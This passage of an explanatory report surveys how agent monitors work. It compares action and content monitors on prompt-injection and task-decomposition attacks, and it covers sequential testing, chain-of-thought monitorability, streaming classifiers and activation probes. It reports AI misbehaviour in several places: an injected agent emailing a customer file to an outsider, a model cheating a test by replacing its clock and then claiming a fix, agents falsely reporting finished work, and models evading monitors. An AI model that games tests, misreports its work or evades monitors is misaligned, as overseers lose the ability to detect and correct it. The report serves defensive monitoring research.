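| Judges actions, whole conversation | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Judges actions, current message only | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 | 82% | 62% |
| Judges actions, extracted quotations | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90% |

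On decomposition, judging content works slightly better, which makes sense because the attacker is the user, whose messages contain the plan. On injection, it is barely better than random guessing because of how Pramod and colleagues built the harmless traces. Every trace contains a planted instruction, which the agent ignores in the harmless ones. The content monitor reacted to the instruction either way and gave 63% of the harmless traces the top score of 10, so no threshold could keep its false alarm rate below 63%.

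This demanding test is well designed for checking whether a monitor can distinguish an agent that obeyed an attack from one that did not, and the action monitor passed it easily. The content monitor would do better on ordinary traffic, where few harmless runs contain an attack. Some operators would also want an alarm for an attack that failed.

The result also holds for models other than Gemma. Across the nine models that ran both versions, the content monitor's AUC on injection ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. The action monitor's AUC, measured on ten models, ranged from 0.81 for Qwen3.5 2B to 0.99 for Qwen3.6 27B. Gemma reached an AUC of 0.921 when reading only the agent's current message, so most of the benefit on injection came without any context.

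It is harder to tell which change produced the improvement, because the two main monitors differ in both the question they answer and the messages they score. The content monitor scores additional messages, including the tool result that contains the planted instruction. A second comparison started with a prompt from earlier work that shows the monitor only user and tool messages. Adding the agent's messages and asking about its latest action raised the AUC on injection from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6, but these two changes were also made together.

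The results for guard models suggest that the question a monitor is set to answer matters a good deal. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, scored each of the agent's messages, as the action monitor did. Its AUC was 0.913 on the main decomposition traces and 0.803 on injection, while Qwen3Guard's fell from 0.897 to 0.634. Pramod and colleagues attribute the drop to the categories of harm these models learned, none of which describes an agent acting on an instruction its user never gave. By contrast, making prompted monitors reason at length before scoring had little effect on decomposition, raising the AUC by 0.013 to 0.036 with Gemma and lowering it by 0.004 to 0.024 with Qwen3.6.

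### Early flags and refusals

The monitors that judged actions did much worse on timing. On decomposition, they flagged 78% to 94% of harmful traces, but placed their first flag inside the harm window on only 33% to 50%. Nearly all the misplaced first flags came before the window.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the study chose each threshold after seeing how it performed on the same traces. With thresholds set on a separate set of harmless traces, the main action monitor's share in the window fell from 43% to 21%, and it flagged 13% of harmless traces instead of the intended 10%. The simpler monitor, which read only the current message, overtook it by staying at 33%.

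Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting the deceptive email or searching for a target's credentials, which the labeling rules deliberately place before the window. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and only one was a mistake. Many operators would welcome an alarm during preparation for a real attack, but preparation often looks the same in harmless work, and an agent that stops at every ambiguous draft is not very useful.

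The timing results give little support to the case for judging actions. The action monitor scored 43% on timing and the content monitor 17%, but most of that gap arises because the content monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the agent committed to it, which the metric doesn't count. When the study ignored the content monitor's scores on messages from users and tools, its figure rose to 41%. In practice, the earlier flag would have been just as useful. The main evidence for judging actions is the injection result.

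The refusal traces test whether a monitor responds to harm the agent commits or merely to harm someone proposes. In one version, the agent refuses at the first harmful point, so it never does anything counted as harmful. The monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these traces on most models, several times the intended limit of 10%. The main content monitor flagged 82% to 99% on the nine models with a usable threshold. It typically scored the refusal itself above 8, apparently because a message that declines to help with fraud mentions fraud. The action monitors nearly always scored the refusal close to 1, but they flagged earlier messages, when the agent was still helping.

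These flags waste a reviewer's time if the operator wants to stop harmful actions, but many of them are correct if the operator wants to identify users who are attempting misuse. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they are based on an earlier round of labels. A later round moved the first harmful point in 294 of the 548 source traces and found no harmful action in another 42.

### How far the benchmark supports the case

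Simulated tools make the task cleaner than real work. The model that invented the tool results for the decomposition traces also knew the attacker's goal, so it could have left clues that wouldn't appear in the output of a real mail server or database. Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 harmful traces with the goal hidden from the model, and the content monitor performed almost as well (its AUC after eight messages was 0.881, down from 0.885). This rules out one kind of clue for one monitor, but it doesn't show how any of these monitors would handle the long, messy output of real tools.

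An LLM, Claude Opus 5, also decided where the harm begins in the decomposition traces by marking the first harmful commitment. GPT-5.6 Sol independently labeled 40 of the traces, and the two models chose the same message in 27. They disagreed mainly over whether an action was harmful at all, which is what the monitors have to judge. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 supposedly harmful traces, and the study left these out of the timing results.

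A false-positive rate of 10% is also lenient, since a firm with 10,000 harmless runs a day would have to review 1,000 of them. At a rate of 2%, five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type had no usable threshold with Gemma.

The benchmark does not cover harm that starts with the model. In its one evasion experiment, an outside attacker reworded parts of a finished trace but left the harmful calls in place, which defeated the action monitor in at most 2 of 40 traces. An agent that chooses its own actions can evade a monitor much more often. In SLEIGHT-Bench, a test that Pramod and colleagues cite, the agent is the adversary, and a monitor using Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten attempts at a 1% false-positive rate. The same question may apply to every source of harm, but a good result against users and third parties does not carry over to a model that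 is trying to avoid detection.

The study also compares ways of framing monitors that score whole messages, but it does not compare scoring tokens with scoring actions. None of its prompted monitors scores individual tokens, and what it calls an action includes the sentence in which the agent announces a tool call. In the decomposition traces, the labeled harm window must begin at such an announcement. For some injection cases, the researchers told Gemma to open with a message stating concretely what the agent was about to do and to whom. A monitor that flags that message is judging the agent's conduct by its text. Many real agents call tools without announcing them. A test of tokens against actions would have to remove the announcements and score the same traces both by token and by action.

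## How evidence adds up over tokens and actions

A monitor that scores an agent after every step repeatedly checks whether the scores so far look more like those of a safe run or an unsafe one. It can raise an alarm as soon as the evidence is clear enough. Statisticians call this sequential testing, and Abraham Wald published the classic version in the 1940s, according to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024). The theory applies to any stream of scores, whether the steps are tokens or actions, so it can be used to compare the benefits and drawbacks of each.

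### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a monitor has given the scores s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>t</sub>. Let p<sub>unsafe</sub> be the probability of that sequence in unsafe runs and p<sub>safe</sub> its probability in safe ones. The likelihood ratio is

M<sub>t</sub> = p<sub>unsafe</sub>(s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>t</sub>) / p<sub>safe</sub>(s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>t</sub>), with M<sub>0</sub> = 1.

A ratio of 8 means that the scores so far are eight times as likely in an unsafe run as in a safe one. Unsafe runs are rare in ordinary traffic, so a run with this ratio may still be more likely to be safe than unsafe.

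In safe runs the ratio goes up and down, but its average stays at 1. This makes it an e-process, which is a running total of evidence that never goes below zero and whose average in safe runs is at most 1, whatever rule decides when to stop looking. Every e-process obeys a bound that Jean Ville proved in 1939:

P<sub>safe</sub>(M<sub>t</sub> ≥ 1/α at any step t) ≤ α.

If the monitor stops at the first step where the ratio reaches 1/α, or at the end of the run if it never does, the average ratio at the stopping point across safe runs is at most 1. If more than a fraction α of safe runs reached 1/α, those runs alone would push the average above 1. So a monitor that raises an alarm at a ratio of 20 will wrongly flag at most 5% of safe runs, no matter how many steps they have.

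The bound on false alarms requires the correct p<sub>safe</sub>, but it holds even if p<sub>unsafe</sub> is wrong, because the ratio averages 1 in safe runs whichever distribution is in the numerator. An attacker who behaves unlike anything the operator has seen therefore can't cause extra false alarms in safe runs. The attacker can still keep the ratio low and escape detection, and Ville's inequality doesn't prevent this.

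### The invoice run as a sequential test

In the earlier example, a monitor gave events 2 to 6 of the invoice run the scores 1, 1, 6, 9 and 2. To turn these into a likelihood ratio, the operator needs to know how often each score occurs in safe and unsafe runs. The figures below are invented.

| Score for an action | In safe runs | In unsafe runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
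| 4 to 7 | 8% | 24% | 3 |
| 8 to 10 | 2% | 16% | 8 |

Most actions look ordinary even in unsafe runs, so a low suspicion score on one action is only weak evidence of safety. If the scores of different actions are independent given whether the run is safe, their likelihood ratios multiply.

| Event | Score | Ratio for this action | M so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: list the invoices | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
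| 3: read the invoice with the planted line | 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 4: read customers.csv | 6 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 5: email the file to the outsider | 9 | 8 | 10.67 |
| 6: email the summary to the user | 2 | 0.67 | 7.11 |

An operator who accepts false alarms in 10% of safe runs sets the threshold at 10, which triggers an alarm at event 5. If the operator accepts false alarms in only 5% of safe runs, the threshold rises to 20 and the theft doesn't trigger an alarm.

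Ville's threshold is stricter than it needs to be here. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, work out exactly where the slack goes. For a threshold *b* and a run of *N* steps, they prove that

1 = b × P<sub>safe</sub>(alarm within N steps) + V + D + R.

*V* is the average amount by which the ratio overshoots the threshold, counting runs without an alarm as zero. *D* is zero for an exact likelihood ratio. *R* is the chance that an unsafe run finishes its *N* steps without an alarm. For runs of five actions with the invented figures and a threshold of 10, the equation becomes 1 = 0.25 + 0.22 + 0 + 0.53. The chance of a false alarm is about 2.5%, a quarter of the 10% limit, and the monitor catches 47% of unsafe runs.

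An operator who knows that no run exceeds five actions can lower the threshold to 8. The chance of a false alarm is then 4.4%, which is within a 5% limit, and the monitor catches the theft at event 5. If runs turn out to be longer, the false alarm rate is no longer guaranteed to stay within that limit.

The ratio in the table also assumes that an unsafe run is unsafe from its first action. In a prompt injection the agent works normally until it reads the planted line, so events 2 and 3 lowered the ratio and the later evidence had to make up for it. A method called CUSUM (cumulative sum), which dates from 1954, avoids this by resetting. If r<sub>t</sub> is the ratio for step *t* alone, it tracks

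C<sub>t</sub> = max(1, C<sub>t−1</sub>) × r<sub>t</sub>, with C<sub>0</sub> = 1.

For the invoice run, C reaches 24 at event 5, which crosses even the threshold of 20. But Ville's bound no longer applies, because every reset creates another chance of a false alarm. With the invented figures, the chance of a false alarm at that threshold is below 2% over five actions but more than a third over 100.

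Researchers have applied CUSUM to steps of different lengths, from single tokens to whole conversation turns. *SafeDream* (2026) adds up risk over the turns of a conversation because a single turn's score is weak and noisy. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) checks token by token for a sustained rise in the model's uncertainty, ignoring brief spikes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM to catch failures of tool-using agents while the agents are still running.

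### What grouping tokens changes

With exact likelihoods, grouping tokens into actions does not change the total evidence. For example, if the function name `send_email` in event 5's tool call has a likelihood ratio of 1, the outsider's address a ratio of 4, and the attachment a ratio of 2, each given the parts before it, their product is 8, the same as the ratio for the whole call. This holds for any text, because the probability of a sequence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

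With a token monitor, the ratio rises partway through the call. It is 5.33 after the address, so a monitor with a threshold of 5 would raise an alarm before the model had written the file name. The earlier alarm helps little with blocking, since the email can't go out until the call is complete.

Grouping tokens is different from discarding them. If a monitor keeps only the name of each function, events 5 and 6 become indistinguishable. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, use a result called log-optimality, which implies that such losses never help on average. In unsafe runs, the logarithm of the exact likelihood ratio grows at least as fast on average as that of any other e-process. A ratio computed from a summary at a given step is also valid evidence about the full record, so

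E<sub>unsafe</sub>[log M<sub>summary</sub>] ≤ E<sub>unsafe</sub>[log M<sub>full</sub>].

Giving a whole action a single score from 1 to 10 also discards much of the evidence. In theory, a monitor should read every token and keep everything, so the case for monitoring actions has to rest on practical limits.

An LLM judge does not compute exact likelihoods, and extra text can distract it. In *StepShield* (2026), which tests detectors of rogue agents, a judge that read only the current step had a recall of 58%. Recall rose to 62% when the judge also read the five preceding steps, but was 60% when it read all the preceding steps. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that more context always helps.

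Averaging the evidence from a token monitor and an action monitor that run side by side can overstate it, as Choe and Ramdas (2024) show in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*. They ran a test of randomness that uses a summary of the data on random sequences of zeros and ones, and stopped each run when five zeros in a row appeared in the raw data. Over 10,000 runs, the evidence against randomness averaged 1.39, although a valid e-process can average at most 1. The average was too high because the stopping rule used details that the summary left out. Choe and Ramdas provide a correction, but it weakens the evidence somewhat. It is simpler to give each monitor its own alarm threshold, because Ville's bound on alarms holds whatever else the operator looks at. Two monitors with limits of 5% each will together flag at most 10% of safe runs.

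### Learning the ratios from labeled traces

The true distributions of a monitor's scores are unknown, so the operator has to estimate them from traces labeled safe or unsafe. A run of 50 actions with 400 tokens each has 20,000 token scores but usually only one label. A few hundred such traces may be enough to learn how 50 action scores behave together, but they are far too few for 20,000 token scores.

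Small errors also compound. If a monitor multiplies estimated ratios and each one is 1% too high, the product is 64% too high after 50 actions and too high by a factor of more than 10<sup>86</sup> after 20,000 tokens. Real errors partly cancel out, but in a token monitor they must cancel almost perfectly for the product to be accurate.

The estimates are even harder to make because each token strongly predicts the next. Suppose the name `customers.csv` takes four tokens and the first has a ratio of 3. Once the model has written that token, the other three are nearly certain in both safe and unsafe runs, so their correct ratios are close to 1 and the combined ratio stays near 3. A monitor that treats the tokens as independent could count the same evidence four times and get 3<sup>4</sup> = 81, which would trigger an alarm at a 5% limit. Actions also depend on one another, as in the theft in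 events 4 and 5, but there are far fewer of these dependencies to learn.

### The cost of repeated looks

Many monitors never compute a likelihood ratio. They compare each score with a fixed threshold, and every comparison, or look, is another chance of a false alarm. If each look has a false-positive rate of *p* and the looks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* looks is

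1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

With a false-positive rate of 0.4% per look, 50 looks give an 18% chance of a false alarm. With 20,000 looks, a false alarm is almost certain, and keeping the chance at 18% would require a rate of about 0.001% per look.

These figures overstate the problem for tokens, because the scores of neighboring tokens tend to rise and fall together. If all 20,000 looks always gave the same result, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.4% for the whole trace. If the scores moved in blocks of 400 tokens, the 20,000 looks would be equivalent to 50 independent ones. However the scores are related, the false-alarm rate for a trace with *n* looks is at least the rate for a single look and at most *n* times that rate. For 50 looks, that is between 0.4% and 20%. An operator can find the actual rate only by measuring it on whole traces.

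Repeated checks are a weaker argument against token monitoring than they appear from the raw arithmetic. A monitor that uses an exact likelihood ratio needs no correction for them, because Ville's bound limits the probability of a false alarm across all steps at once. A monitor with a fixed threshold can also control false alarms if the operator sets the threshold using the highest suspicion score in each safe trace. More checks then reduce recall, because they make a high score in a safe trace more likely, so the threshold must be higher.

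### E-valuator

E-valuator applies this theory to agents. It turns the scores that a separate verifier model gives after each step into an alarm with a limit on false alarms. It needs a set of labeled traces, which it splits at random into two parts.

It uses one part to estimate the likelihood ratio. For each step *t*, a simple statistical model (logistic regression) learns to predict from the scores so far whether the run will succeed. If g<sub>t</sub> is the predicted chance of success and π the share of all runs that succeed, Bayes' rule gives

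M<sub>t</sub> = (1 − g<sub>t</sub>) / g<sub>t</sub> × π / (1 − π).

E-valuator uses the other part of the data to set the threshold. It records the highest ratio that each successful trace reached at any step and picks a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. Because each maximum is taken over the whole trace, the threshold accounts for repeated checks and dependence between steps. The guarantee has a small probability δ of failing because of an unlucky sample.

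Setting the threshold requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful traces, regardless of how many steps each trace has. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues assign 90% of the operator's limit to α and 10% to δ. A limit of 10% then requires at least 49 successful traces, and a limit of 1% at least 765.

The experiments tested three agents on six sets of mathematics problems and question-answering tasks. Two of them, Aviary and OctoTools, call tools, and an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, scored their traces after each tool call. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned step by step without tools. A run counted as bad if its final answer was wrong, so these results don't measure harm. The table shows four methods on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a false-positive limit of 40% per trace.

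| Method | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, fixed threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, Ville's threshold (relaxed at the last step) | 41% | 84% |
| Raw scores, threshold set on labeled traces | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator: estimated ratio, threshold set on labeled traces | 31% | 78% |

Ville's threshold exceeded its limit on four of the six datasets, though by only one point on this dataset. Sadhuka and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated ratios, which covered only a handful of scores per run. With one score per token, the errors would probably be much larger.

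The two methods with thresholds set on labeled traces stayed within the limit, and E-valuator caught more than twice as many bad runs as the other. Part of its advantage may come from the verifier. The raw-score method reached only 12%, well below the 40% limit, which could happen if Haiku gave many traces the same score. Combining several scores breaks such ties. A 40% limit is also far too high for most safety monitors, and the size of the gap may differ at stricter limits.

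All this is necessary even with a well-calibrated verifier, because calibration doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate. Calibration means that among runs with a predicted success rate of 50%, half succeed. Sadhuka and colleagues construct a counterexample in which a verifier accurately gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the remaining 1% a 50% chance. A monitor that flags every run with a predicted chance of 1% or less has a false-positive rate of about 50%, not the 1% one might expect, because about half of all successful runs come from the group with a 0.5% chance.

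### One calibrated threshold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, asked whether sequential methods are worth their added complexity. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's safety score drops below a fixed threshold. They set this threshold on labeled data in two ways. One keeps the false-positive rate within the limit on average over possible samples of labeled data, and the stricter one does so for nearly all such samples. They compared both with two versions of E-valuator, one using Ville's threshold and one using a threshold set on labeled traces. All four monitors received the same scores.

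None of the experiments involved an agent that calls tools:

| Data | What the monitor watched | Step | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 (90% correct) and Mistral-7B (26% correct) | reasoning step | a model trained to judge mathematical steps |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers | turn | Llama Guard |
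| FineHarm | single answers to harmful and harmless requests | token | a small Qwen model trained on this dataset |

On MATH, the stricter single threshold had about the same recall as E-valuator with a threshold set on labeled traces. E-valuator with Ville's threshold caught the most wrong answers at low false-positive limits, but with Mistral it exceeded the 5% and 10% limits. On the chat data, E-valuator had the highest recall for Red Teaming, and the single thresholds had the highest for FineHarm.

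The single thresholds raised their alarms earlier on all three datasets, after about half of the solution on MATH. This is an advantage for a blocking monitor, but the measure somewhat overstates it because it averages the delay only over the unsafe runs that each monitor caught. A monitor that catches additional hard cases late in the run will look slower, even if it is as fast on the easy ones.

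These results conflict with those on HotpotQA, where a threshold on raw scores did badly. The verifiers may explain the difference. Schirmer and colleagues mostly used models trained for the purpose, which output finely graded probabilities, whereas Haiku wrote out an estimate. Combining a score with earlier ones helps less when it already reflects everything up to that point. An operator with a good verifier can probably start with a single threshold, which is also easier to explain and needs less data.

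The token monitor on FineHarm reached a recall close to 100%, while the turn monitor on Red Teaming stayed below 80%. This shows that a monitor can score every token without raising too many false alarms. It doesn't show that scoring tokens is better than scoring turns, because the datasets and verifiers differ, and only the FineHarm verifier was trained on examples from its own dataset. Token scoring can work very well when the harm is in the text itself and there are enough labeled examples. It is still an open question whether it would work for tool calls, where the harm depends on what the user asked for.

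Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that needs almost no extra computation: the probabilities that Mistral assigned to its own tokens. They scored each reasoning step by its least probable token. At a false-positive limit of about 30%, this caught around half of the wrong answers, while the trained verifier caught over 90%. Flagging runs at random would catch about 30%, so a model's uncertainty about its own tokens helps only a little in detecting wrong answers.

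Every limit on false alarms in these studies assumes that new traces resemble the labeled ones. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that deployed systems rarely stay the same, because users adapt to earlier answers, the retrieved material changes, and developers update the model. Xie recommends watching the stream of scores for such shifts and rebuilding the guarantee after each one. Each rebuild requires new labels, so monitors that need few labels have an advantage.

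### Tokens and actions on the same traces

No published study seems to score the same agent traces both by token and by action. The closest is *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026), which predicts whether tool-using agents will complete their tasks. One family of its methods uses token probabilities, but only for tokens in the tool call or the message to the user. The paper leaves reasoning tokens to future work, so its results can't show what those tokens would have added.

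Results can depend heavily on how a monitor combines scores. On customer-service tasks for a telecom company, the probability of the agent's first action predicted success for Qwen3.5-9B with an AUC of 0.23, much worse than guessing. Averaging the probability over all turns raised the AUC to 0.73. For GPT-4o mini, the same change lowered it from 0.61 to 0.38. The datasets are small and the margins of error wide, but a difference this large could easily hide any effect of step size.

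The best way to combine scores also depends on the kind of failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) scores each run by its most abnormal step, a rule chosen in advance. Of the four rules compared, this one was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. Averaging the three most abnormal steps worked better on arithmetic problems, where a mistake disturbs several steps slightly. Using only the most abnormal step still worked well on the agent datasets, where the failure shows mainly in the one step at which the agent gives up. A theft like the one in event 5 resembles the agent failures, while a slow decomposition attack may be closer to the arithmetic ones.

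A fair comparison of token and action monitors would have to try several ways of combining each monitor's scores, and hold both monitors to the same false-positive rate per trace. If the comparison fixed the rate per check, the token monitor would raise more false alarms per trace simply because it checks more often.

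## What reasoning and internal activations add

A record of actions is good evidence of what an agent did but weaker evidence of why. For example, the log entry for event 5 of the invoice run would be the same whether the agent had followed the planted line, misread the user's request or set out to leak the file for its own reasons. Some failures, such as deliberately doing badly on a test, may leave no suspicious action. Two other signals might fill these gaps. One is the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. The other is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token.

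### Intent in the reasoning text

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a chain-of-thought monitor to catch reward hacking, in which a model in training earns its reward through a trick instead of doing the task. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a larger OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, includes an example that shows why the reasoning helped. The researchers gave a model a coding task with an impossible time limit, so it could pass the tests only by cheating. In one run, the model considered replacing the clock that the test relied on and wrote that doing so "is arguably cheating".

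A monitor that reads only actions sees the same code but must infer that the new clock defeats the test. The code alone doesn't make the purpose clear, because programmers also replace clocks in tests for legitimate reasons, but the reasoning does. In another run, however, the model cheated without stating any such purpose and told the user that it had implemented the fix.

### Three kinds of evaluation

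Guan and colleagues wanted to measure how often reasoning helps in this way. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of an agent's behavior from what the monitor is shown. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the agent, since reasoning in French does not help a monitor that cannot read French. The reasoning does not have to be a complete account of the model's computation. A later post, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can supply that fact itself can still follow the work.

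Nobody can look inside a model and check whether a hint influenced it, so the study uses three kinds of indirect test.

| Kind of test | How the researchers establish the truth | What the monitor must find | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change the input and measure how behavior shifts | signs that the change influenced the model | adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical question |
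| Process | They choose problems with few possible solution methods | signs of one of those methods | a physics problem that requires one of three known approaches |
| Outcome-property | The result itself reveals the behavior | signs that the model behaved that way | passing the tests of an impossible coding task |

The main metric, g-mean², is recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone:

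g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate).

Unlike F1, this score does not change when harmful cases become rarer. The hypothetical monitor in the first section, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, scores 0.72 on both sets of traces. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

Intervention tests need an adjusted measure of recall because researchers can't tell exactly which answers the intervention caused. Suppose a model guesses among four options and picks option D 25% of the time. Given a hint that the answer is D, it follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, so it picks D in 85%. Researchers can observe only the rise of 60 percentage points, which means that at least 60/85, or 71%, of the D answers must be due to the hint. The true share in this example is 94%, but researchers could not measure it. The metric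 is deliberately lenient and gives a monitor full credit for recall if it flags at least 71% of the D answers. If the monitor flags 60%, its credit is 0.60/0.71, or 0.85.

It was also sensitive to noise. With 30 runs on each side of a comparison, an intervention with no effect can appear to have one by chance, which lowers the monitor's score for missing an influence that didn't exist. One test had shown monitorability falling late in a model's training. When the researchers used 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect was real and the rest to score the monitor, too few valid cases remained from late training to report a result.

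### Action-only and reasoning monitors

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares three views of an agent, mostly with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. The action-only view contains tool calls, tool results and the final answer. The reasoning-only view replaces these with the chain of thought, and the full view contains everything. Reasoning alone beat actions alone by a wide margin at every level of reasoning effort, and the full view generally did best. The paper says that monitoring only actions and outputs "far underperforms" monitoring the reasoning.

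This is the strongest evidence against relying on actions alone, but the headline comparison averages over 13 groups of tests, and only six of them involve tools. Many of the others are about which theorem a model used or whether a hint swayed it, which even a complete log of tool calls could not show. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of how much reading an agent's reasoning would help to detect a stolen file. In the injection traces of Pramod and colleagues, a monitor that read the agent's messages and tool calls caught 99.7% of harmful runs, so reading the reasoning as well could have caught very few more.

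The outcome-property tests are closer to what agent operators worry about. In one, an agent working on a copy of OpenAI's code is told to do a realistic task and a malicious one on the side. The monitor does not see the malicious instruction and has to look for signs of sabotage. Averaged over all these tests, monitors that read reasoning had high recall. When Guan and colleagues examined the misses, nearly all seemed to come from wrong labels, except in a group of tests called Flaky-tools.

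In Flaky-tools, the agent lacks something it needs, or every tool call fails. It counts as misbehaving if it then pretends to have finished. This lie takes no planning, so the agent's reasoning may never mention it. When the tool calls fail, the record of events might be better evidence than the reasoning, since a monitor can compare the error messages with the claim of success.

False positives are harder to judge. The original labels counted failed sabotage attempts as harmless, but monitors often flagged the agents that made them, so the researchers had to filter out some of these cases. An operator would also set the monitors' thresholds on ordinary traffic, which the researchers did not do.

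Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, so operators can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model has similar ability and is easier to monitor, but costs more to run. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also improved monitoring in many of the tests.

### GPT-6 Astra and the decline of readable reasoning

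All of this depends on models continuing to write down what matters. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability in the frontier models they tested. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, compared with earlier models, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The card reports that even monitors that saw everything, rather than only the reasoning, did significantly worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

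OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. The finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. Across all of OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra tended to break security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide one line of reasoning inside text about something else. If it can't, evasion may be mostly limited to tasks it can do with little written reasoning.

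Still, Astra has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol does. In the system card's tests on reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra controlled its reasoning in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%.

The cause is in dispute. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model do part of its reasoning without putting it into words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that the reports had caused undue alarm, because OpenAI had limited its use of the technique. The cause matters less to an operator than the direction of the trend, though it affects whether the next model will be worse.

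A log of actions is just as complete when the agent's reasoning leaves an action out. The mail program records event 5 even if Astra never mentions sending the file. In the system card's sabotage tests, monitors that read actions were much harder to evade than monitors that read only reasoning.

Losing the reasoning does not make the actions more informative. On OpenAI's tests, results fell for monitors with access to everything, which suggests that the actions did not make up for the loss. An agent that deliberately fails a test of its abilities may do nothing that looks suspicious in a log. An operator who has been using the reasoning to tell a theft from a routine email will need other evidence, such as whether the user ever mentioned the recipient. Independent evidence is limited because the UK's AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

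Reasoning can also mislead a monitor, since the agent writes it. Some designers withhold it from the monitor, as Anthropic does with the classifier in its coding agent, Claude Code.

### Classifiers that score text as it streams

A streaming classifier scores a model's output after each token, so software can cut off a harmful answer partway through. Qwen3Guard has a version that works this way, and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and their 2026 successor also score text as it streams. This makes sense when the text itself is harmful. If a user is reading weapon instructions as they appear on the screen, stopping after 50 tokens is much better than stopping after 500.

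A tool call takes effect only once it is complete, so stopping early gains almost nothing. The classifier would also need to recognize that the address and file name in event 5, each ordinary on its own, together amount to theft, which the usual categories of harmful content don't cover.

Tests of ordinary guard models on agent traces illustrate the problem, although these models read finished traces instead of streams. In *TRACES*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several of them on ATBench, a benchmark of tool-using agents in which about half the test traces are unsafe. Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% of the unsafe traces. PolyGuard flagged 87%, but its accuracy of 75% implies that it also flagged more than a third of the safe ones. A streaming classifier trained on labeled tool calls might do much better.

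### Activation probes

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as its input. At each layer of the model, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state, which the model computes anyway in order to choose the next token. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

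p = σ(w · h + b),

where *h* is the hidden state, *w* and *b* are learned from labeled examples, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

A probe can detect information that the model never writes down, so it is an obvious candidate to replace reasoning that has become less informative. It also adds little computation. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a model through an API usually doesn't have.

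Three studies from 2026 examine internal activations at the steps of an agent's run. Tatsat and Shater trained one probe to predict whether an agent needs a tool and another to predict how risky its next tool call will be. Li and colleagues built TRACES, which reads the hidden states of a separate model as that model processes the agent's trace. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) presents DART, which tracks how the agent's own hidden state changes as new material enters its context.

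| | Tool-Need and Tool-Risk probes | TRACES | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose hidden state | the agent's | an outside observer's | the agent's |
| When it gives a score | before each decision whether to call a tool | at each of the agent's actions | when a user message or tool result arrives |
| What it predicts | need for a tool; type of tool call | whether the whole run is unsafe | whether the run is turning harmful |
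| Recall | 74–75% of steps that need a tool; 69–71% of high-risk calls | 92% of unsafe traces (ATBench) | 100% of split-up attacks; 60–85% of injected ones |
| False-positive rate | 23–32% of steps that need no tool; 2–3% of lower-risk calls | about 21% of safe traces | 12% of harmless traces on average; none in the injection test |
| Warning | just before the call | before the last step in 41% of unsafe runs | before the agent's next action |

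The percentages are not comparable across columns, because the three systems predict different things on different data.

### Tool-Need and Tool-Risk

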